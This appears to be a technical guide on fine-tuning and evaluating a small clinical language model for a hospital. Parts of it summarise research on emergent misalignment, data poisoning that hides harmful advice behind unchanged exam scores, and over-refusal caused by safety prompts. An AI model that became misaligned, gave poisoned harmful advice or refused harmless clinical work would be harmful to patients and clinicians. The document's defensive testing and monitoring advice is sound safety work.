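A hospital's dataset will contain some wrong answers, even though clinicians don't write harmful advice on purpose. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary, misalignment appeared when about 25% of the health answers were incorrect, compared with about 75% for code. An internal feature the researchers call the "toxic persona" became more active with as little as 5% incorrect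 data.

In the hospital's training set of 600 answers, 25% would be 150 wrong answers and 5% would be 30. In the *PharmAI* sample, 12% of the answers were faulty, which is between those levels. Neither 25% nor 5% can be taken as a safe limit for QLoRA, because the OpenAI experiments trained all the weights of a much larger model.

Honest mistakes in the training data should also be less dangerous than deliberately bad advice. If every answer recommends something harmful, a harmful persona makes all of them more probable, so training can easily lower the loss by strengthening that persona. Honest mistakes, such as a miscopied clinic date or an outdated dosing rule, have no such common cause. For example, a harmful persona would not make it more probable that "21 March" is miscopied as "12 March".

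An experiment by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, complicates this argument. They trained models with LoRA on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to the same questions from an online chemistry forum. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Most people on such a forum are presumably trying to help, so deliberate harm does not seem to be necessary for broad misalignment. The upvoted answers were presumably mostly correct, so some of the effect may come from the loss of safety training or from the forum's style.

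Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the bad training data fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not clearly reduce misalignment in models that learned the data equally well. Stopping training early might limit misalignment, but it would also limit what the model learned from correct answers.

Broad misalignment therefore seems unlikely if a hospital's training data has only a few scattered errors, though none of these experiments tests 600 clinical answers with honest mistakes. The mistakes could still teach the model wrong doses and confident guessing. The most worrying errors for misalignment are those that repeat the same kind of harmful advice, such as a template that tells every patient to ignore bleeding while taking an anticoagulant. Staff should look for such patterns when they check the answers against the summaries.

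Sabotage is harder to notice. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that poisoned training data greatly increased harmful advice but barely changed scores on medical exams (*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*).

### Remedies and their cost in accuracy

The remedies in the table were tested on different models with different harmful requests, so their results can't be ranked against each other.

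| Remedy | Model and training data | Harmful responses without → with remedy | Task accuracy without → with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 added safety examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 31.8% → 19.7% | Not measured |
| RefusalGuard | Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA | 33–38% → 4–5% | 79.2% → 77.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 6.9% → 3.2% | 68.5% → 67.8% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 6.9% → 2.5% | 68.5% → 49.7% |
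| Reminder in the prompt | 17 models controlling a robot | 90.1% → 84.6% | Not measured |

Safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, are the easiest remedy to add to a QLoRA run. They helped only partly in Qi's experiment, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate had started at 5.5%, and doubling the number of examples to 1,000 brought no further improvement. The hospital could include a few dozen among the 150 general requests it was considering. It should also add harmless requests that sound similar, such as a question about the maximum safe dose of morphine, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse every mention of an overdose.

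RefusalGuard lost only 1.7 points of accuracy on MedQA, but it edits the model's internal vectors instead of training a LoRA adapter, so the hospital would need different training software. The published results also do not cover a 4-bit base model.

SafeLoRA modifies an adapter after training. It compares the weights of a chat model with those of the version without safety training, and treats the difference as the part of the weights that matters for safety. Where the adapter's change differs too much from this part, SafeLoRA replaces the change with its projection onto it. This requires no extra data or training, but the developer must have released both versions of the model.

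The loss of accuracy from SafeLoRA varied widely in Vishnubhotla's tests. On mathematics, one SafeLoRA version of Llama 3.1 8B halved the rate of harmful replies and lost less than a point of accuracy, while the safest version lost almost 19 points. On a set of harder science questions, SafeLoRA made Qwen3-8B less accurate and less safe.

Adding a reminder to be responsible is easy, but with it the worst robot-control models still violated the ethical principles in most cases. The reminder also made the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

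**Remedies for emergent misalignment.** Inoculation uses training prompts that openly ask for the bad behaviour, so the model can produce it without changing its general character. In Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment, this reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero and made the model's code more coherent. The method is a poor fit for a hospital because the hospital would have to know which answers were bad, and could then correct them instead. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the OpenAI team realigned a misaligned model with a small amount of further training on corrective examples.

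### Testing refusals at the hospital

Staff can write 100 harmful requests that might come up on a ward, half of them with a discharge summary attached, and 50 harmless requests that sound similar. They should run all 150 with the adapter off and then on, using the exact 4-bit copy of the model they intend to serve, since rounding the weights can by itself change which requests the model refuses. Two people can then independently record whether each reply refuses, whether it gives harmful help, and whether it makes sense.

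Suppose the untuned model gives harmful help on 6 of the 100 requests and the tuned model on 19, including the original 6. Thirteen replies have become harmful and none has become safe, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital could then add safety examples, try a lower learning rate, or apply SafeLoRA if both versions of its base model are available. After each change, it would need to test both accuracy and refusals again.

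Staff can check for emergent misalignment by asking the model eight open questions unrelated to medicine, such as what it would do with great power, and collecting 25 replies to each. At the 22% rate seen after training on bad medical advice, about 44 of the 200 replies would be misaligned. At a 1% rate, staff would have about a 13% chance of seeing no misaligned replies, so a clean result would rule out a high rate of misalignment but not a low one.

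## Testing the model before use

The hospital has checked for forgotten skills and weakened refusals. It still has to measure whether the tuned model answers discharge questions better than the original model, and how often the tuned model makes an error that could hurt a patient.

### Five versions, one set of questions

Staff can start by running five versions of the model on the 200 validation questions, using the same summaries and scoring rules each time. The scores below are invented.

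| Version | Correct answers | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. 16-bit base model with its best prompt | 150 | | |
| B. 4-bit base model with the same prompt | 147 | A | Rounding the weights |
| C. Version B with retrieval | 151 | B | Supplying documents |
| D. 4-bit base model with its adapter | 172 | B | The adapter and the training data together |
| E. The exact build that staff would use | 149 | D | Merging, further rounding and serving software |

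In this example, rounding barely changed the score and training added 25 correct answers, but the build for staff lost 23 of them. The hospital should check the merge for a fault before it blames the training data. If version E is just version D running in the serving software, the two should agree on almost every question.

Separating the effects of the adapter from those of the data takes extra training runs. To test the data, the hospital can keep the adapter settings fixed and compare training on 300 answers with training on 600, or compare training on the 600 answers before and after removing unsupported claims. To test the adapter, it can keep the 600 answers and compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model needs more memory than a 24 GB card has. A 1-billion-parameter model needs about 12 GB plus room for intermediate results, so the hospital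 could run the comparison at that size, though the result might not carry over to the larger model.

Each method also needs its own learning rate. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) followed good practice by testing its tuned and untuned models on the same test set, but it used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA usually needs a rate at least ten times higher than full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both can make LoRA look worse than it is.

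A model's test score can depend heavily on the scoring rules. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 0.232 to 0.566 for the same output.

Scores on the validation questions will be somewhat inflated, so both the exact build that staff would use and the best untuned alternative should be tested on the final 200 questions.

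### Scores that reward wording

ROUGE-L measures the overlap between an answer and a reference answer by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come between them.

If the reference answer is "apixaban 5 mg twice a day", the answer "apixaban 10 mg twice a day" gets a ROUGE-L F1 score of 0.83 because five of its six words match, even though it doubles the dose. "The patient takes 5 mg of apixaban every twelve hours" is correct but scores only 0.25.

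Mansha (2025), in *Resource-Efficient Fine-Tuning of LLaMA-3.2-3B*, used QLoRA to train a 3-billion-parameter model on worked medical reasoning. ROUGE-L was 0.3052 both before and after training, yet Mansha describes the tuned model as showing its intermediate steps more often. One explanation in the paper is that ROUGE-L is insensitive to such improvements, but a real change in wording would almost certainly alter the fourth decimal place. The evaluation may therefore have scored the same outputs twice by mistake.

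Overlap scores can also rise without any sign that the answers are medically better. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Metrics Disagree*, trained Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 5,000 synthetic conversations between patients and doctors. ROUGE-L rose from 0.170 to 0.206 on 84 test conversations. When GPT-4 graded answers to 20 questions, the average accuracy score fell from 2.80 to 2.65 out of 5. Twenty questions are too few to show that the model got worse, but the grades give no evidence that accuracy improved along with ROUGE-L.

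### What exam scores leave out

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on licensing-style exams and 45% to 69% on tests based on clinical practice. The tests were run on different models and scored differently, so a lack of skill may not explain the whole gap.

Part of a model's exam score comes from the question format. In *Green Shielding* (2026), hiding the answer options lowered accuracy on MedQA by 22.2%. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), shuffling the options changed 59.1% of a medical model's answers. Some exam questions are also faulty. A physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* (2026) found some that nobody could answer because images or other information were missing.

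Accuracy per question also overstates how many patients a model gets entirely right. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (Cha, Zhao and Zong, 2026) tested models on 189 cases from the Chinese licensing exam, each with two to four questions. DeepSeek-R1 answered 89.9% of the questions correctly but got every question right in only 79.9% of the cases, which is roughly what would happen if its errors were independent. On that assumption, if the hospital's model is right 90% of the time and staff ask five questions about each patient, all five answers will be right for only 59% of patients.

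### Language models as judges

Many studies use a language model to grade written answers because clinicians' time is expensive. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared three leading commercial models with physicians on five grading tasks. The table gives the percentage of answers on which the graders agreed.

| Task | Physicians with each other | Best of the three models with physicians |
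|---|---|---|
| Published diagnostic puzzles | 92 | 87 |
| NEJM Healer cases | 77 | 82 |
| Emergency department cases | 88 | 91 |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67 | 68 |
| Decisions about management | 95 | 84 |

The best model matched the physicians on three of the five tasks, but which model was best depended on the task. A hospital that chose its judge by reputation could therefore easily choose the wrong one. On the landmark cases, for example, Gemini reached 68%, while GPT-5 reached 30% and Claude 28%.

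An LLM judge's agreement with experts also depends on which experts serve as the reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found a median agreement rate of 83% across the 13 that supplied comparable rates. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

High agreement with clinicians doesn't show that a judge can catch errors. If 190 of 200 answers are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with the clinicians 95% of the time but finds none of the ten errors. A better test is to plant errors and count how many the judge catches. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a majority vote of language models caught 87% of planted faults, and adding fixed rules raised this to 97%. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% overall but passed all 38 runs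 in which the software agent had skipped a required laboratory check.

Answers about missing information need particularly careful grading. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), which used 50 such items, all four language-model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of models scored within one point of clinicians 79% to 93% of the time. Agreement was lowest on clinical safety, where the panel tended to be stricter than the clinicians.

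Language models can also rank competing systems differently from physicians. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from four systems, and three of the underlying models made the same comparisons. The models' average rank correlations with the physicians, where 1 means identical rankings, were −0.20, 0.27 and 0.47, and combining all three models gave −0.07. With only four systems, a few swaps in the ranking change these numbers a lot, and the models and physicians generally agreed on the best system.

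In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), by contrast, a panel of models agreed with the main expert panel more closely than a second group of human experts did, though the second group scored only 30 cases and the models scored 300.

Training a judge on local examples can improve it. Buckley's team used LoRA to train a 32-billion-parameter judge on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task, which raised its agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 points. Putting scored examples in the same model's prompt did not consistently help. The published judge needs a GPU with 80 GB of memory, which is more than the invented hospital has.

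A judge is most useful to the hospital during development, when staff may want to score dozens of trial runs. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) treats a judge's scores as a way to sort cases and recommends that blinded clinicians review 20% to 30% of the cases. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, calibrated their judge against physicians separately for each criterion, which would show whether a judge assesses clarity well but is poor at spotting dangerous doses.

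Clinicians can grade the final test without an automated judge. If two clinicians each spend two minutes on every answer, grading two versions of the model on 200 questions takes about 27 hours of their combined time.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the model makes no serious errors in *n* independent cases. The true error rate could still be above zero, and the usual upper limit is the rate *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

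$$(1-p)^n=0.05, \qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Cases with no serious error | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends publishing this limit alongside any result with no observed errors. Otherwise, readers may conclude that the true error rate is zero.

The row for 40 cases matters because the hospital's final 200 questions are not all independent. If clinicians wrote five questions about each summary, the questions cover only 40 patients, and a confusing drug list in one summary could cause several errors. The strongest claim the hospital can then make is that fewer than 7.2% of patients would have a serious error among their five answers.

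Comparing two models takes more cases. Suppose one makes serious errors in 1% of cases and the other in 3%. If each model gets its own set of cases, the number needed per model is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 765$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Giving both models the same cases is more efficient. A case on which both are right, or both wrong, cannot show which model is better, so McNemar's test uses only the cases on which exactly one of them fails. Let *b* be the share of cases that only the worse model gets wrong, and *c* the share that only the better model gets wrong. The formula that Kotawala (2026) gives in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* is then equivalent to

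$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[b+c-(b-c)^2\right]}{(b-c)^2}$$

| Design | Cases to collect |
|---|---|
| Separate cases for each model | 1,530 |
| Same cases, unrelated errors | 765 |
| Same cases, half of the better model's errors shared | 580 |
| Same cases, all of the better model's errors shared | 385 |

A tuned model and its base model will probably share many errors, since both may get the same badly written summary wrong. If the more accurate model made only errors that the other also made, it would be right and the other wrong in about eight of the 385 cases. Six such cases, with none favoring the other model, would be enough for a statistically significant result.

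Even 385 is nearly twice the size of the hospital's final set. With 200 independent questions, the hospital has an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy gap of about 7.5 points if the two versions differ in correctness on 15% of questions. It cannot expect to tell a serious error rate of 1% from one of 3%. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends calculating the sample size in advance from the smallest difference that would matter clinically, which would show this problem before grading starts.

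### Writing and grading the final test

An accuracy score counts a wrong date format and a doubled dose equally, so clinicians should instead grade each answer by the harm it could cause if someone acted on it.

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| None | The right drug, dose and frequency |
| Minor | The right answer in the wrong format |
| Moderate | The scan date, without who arranges the scan |
| Serious | Apixaban 10 mg instead of 5 mg, or a stopped drug listed as current |

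Reviewers need to grade omissions as well as false statements, because a fluent answer can leave out an essential drug. A finer grading scale may only add noise. *CQA-Eval* (2025) found that distinctions such as that between "agree" and "partially agree" made clinicians' ratings less consistent without adding anything useful.

**Unanswerable questions.** If one question in ten asks for information that the summary lacks, the final set contains only about 20 such questions. Even if the model makes no errors on those 20, the upper limit on its error rate is 14%. The hospital can build a larger set from paired questions like those suggested for training. Staff take 100 new summaries that each contain the answer to a question, delete the relevant line from a copy of each, and ask the same question about both versions.

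The final test questions come from the latest months, but all from one hospital. To test the model elsewhere, the hospital could ask a clinic that receives its patients for 100 summaries. If accuracy falls from 87% on the hospital's questions to 60% on the clinic's summaries, the hospital has no reason to doubt its local result, but it shouldn't share the model.

Sampling can make a model answer the same question differently from run to run. If an answer goes wrong in one run out of ten, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and ten runs have a 65% chance. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to use a few early runs to decide which prompts to run more often. The hospital could run most questions three times and those about doses ten times. Setting the software to choose the most probable token removes most of this variation,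 and staff can then ask each question again in different words.

Running the model ten times on each of 100 questions gives a better estimate of its performance on those questions, but it is not equivalent to testing the model on 1,000 different questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula with separate terms for the number of questions and the number of runs per question.

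Reviewers should not know which version of the model wrote an answer, and staff should randomise the order of the answers. If only the tuned model uses the hospital's format, reviewers may recognise its answers even when the name is hidden. They can first check the facts in each answer as a list of plain claims, then rate the style. Two clinicians should grade independently, and a third should settle disagreements about serious errors.

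### Two tests in hospitals

Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) come closest to this kind of test for a QLoRA model in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*. At a 500-bed Swiss hospital, they trained Mixtral 8×7B to write German discharge notes for patients admitted for planned chemotherapy, acute coronary syndrome or acute lower back pain, using a separate training set of 1,028 to 1,920 notes for each. The models ran in 4 bits on two 48 GB GPUs inside the hospital.

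Five set-ups each wrote notes for the same 30 cases. Nine physicians graded all 150 notes on a scale from 9 to 45, without knowing which set-up had produced which note. The table shows three of the set-ups, which share a base model. The ROUGE-L scores cover only the simpler half of the cases.

| Set-up | ROUGE-L | Median physician score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.128 | 28 |
| Instructions and four examples | 0.209 | 32 |
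| QLoRA | 0.346 | 33 |

In a study by Burn and colleagues, QLoRA scored about two-thirds higher on ROUGE-L than prompting with four examples, but its median physician score was only one point higher. They conclude that fine-tuning substantially improves performance, but the physicians' scores support that conclusion only when fine-tuning is compared with prompting without examples.

Any two physicians preferred the same set-up only 62% to 74% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The language-model judge agreed with individual physicians 46% to 58% of the time, so it was close to useless as a substitute for them.

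Four other physicians then tried to tell the tuned model's notes from human ones and were right 51.7% of the time. This shows that the model had learned the house style, but not that its notes were accurate. It also means readers cannot rely on odd phrasing to spot errors.

Burn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not count hallucinations systematically. The physicians rated freedom from hallucination on a five-point scale, which gives no error rate. Even if they had found no hallucinations in the 30 cases, the true rate could have been as high as 9.5% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). The test also used past records from one hospital, chosen at random rather than from a later period. It did not include a 16-bit version of the model for comparison, so it could not measure the effect of rounding.

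A Dutch study is a better guide to how many cases to review. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight blinded clinicians assessed 292 pairs of summaries, each with one by a physician and one by a language model built into the hospital's record system. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both. But a summary's two reviewers both trusted it for 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's, and reviewers rejected nine of the model's summaries, or 3.1%. With 292 cases, the 95% interval for that rejection rate is about 1.6% to 5.8%. The study did not compare the model with its own base model, so it cannot show what any tuning contributed.

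Prospective tests of small QLoRA models, in which researchers follow real use as it happens, are hard to find. Burn and colleagues leave measuring time saved and other practical outcomes to later studies. Gong and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that only 5% of 761 evaluations of medical language models used data from real patient care.

The hypothetical hospital can run a small prospective test without exposing patients to the model. For a month or two, staff type their questions as usual and find the answers themselves, while the model generates answers that they don't see. Clinicians later grade the model's answers. The test also supplies the additional cases the final set needs, using questions that staff actually ask.

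### When to stop

The hospital should write down its rules for approving the model before anyone sees the final scores. It might require a clear gain over the best untuned version, no rise in invented answers to unanswerable questions, and a serious error rate of no more than 1%.

The last rule requires 299 independent cases with no serious error, 473 with one, or 628 with two. The hospital has to choose one of these plans in advance. If it starts with 299 cases and extends the test whenever it finds a serious error, a model with a true serious-error rate of exactly 1% will pass at one of the three points about 9% of the time, instead of 5%.

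Results will often be inconclusive. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which proposes an audit of errors that clinicians and a model share, recommends grading more cases or restricting use when the confidence interval includes the acceptable limit. The hospital could let staff ask about follow-up appointments while it collects more evidence on doses. If the tuned model clearly fails, the hospital should return to the untuned model. Adjusting the settings until the tuned model passes the same 200 questions would turn the final set into a second validation set.

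### After release

Staff should see a label on every answer from the model and a link to the line of the summary that supports the answer. The software should record the question, the answer and the exact version of the model so clinicians can investigate errors.

Clinicians could then grade 50 randomly chosen answers a week. If 1% of answers contain serious errors, they should find about two every four weeks, and finding six or more in that time would be a reason to suspend the model. A steady 1% rate would cause a false alarm in fewer than 2% of four-week periods. A rise to 3% would trigger the alarm in about 55% of them, so the hospital might not notice the rise for a month or two. Staff reports can reveal a problem sooner, and one error that harms a patient is reason enough to suspend the model at once. If the adapter is separate, staff can switch it off and continue with the untuned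 model, provided it passed its own tests.

Simple counts can also give early warning. A sudden change in the length of answers, or in how often the model finds no answer in the summary, may mean that a ward has changed its template.

| Change | What to do before staff use it |
|---|---|
| New base model | Train a new adapter and repeat every test |
| New 4-bit format, merge or serving software | Run the old and new builds on the same questions, and repeat the refusal tests |
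| New training data or settings | Repeat the checks for forgetting, refusals and serious errors |
| New ward, summary template or protocol | Test on new cases from that source |

A new quantised copy needs testing even if its average score is unchanged. Singh examined 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In a separate experiment, Singh compared the 4-bit methods GPTQ and AWQ, and drawing a different sample of text to guide the rounding reversed their ranking in five of eight comparisons.

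To show that a new build is equivalent to the old one, the hospital has to set a margin for the difference in accuracy and test enough questions. If one build is right and the other wrong on 12% of questions, which is typical of Singh's data, showing that their accuracy is within 2 points takes about 1,855 questions. A margin of 5 points takes about 300. Neither margin rules out rare serious errors, so clinicians should also read every changed answer about a drug or dose.

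Each major retest needs some new questions, because the hospital will have used the old ones to make decisions. Staff can take them from the graded answers in the weekly reviews, as long as they keep those patients' data out of any later training set.
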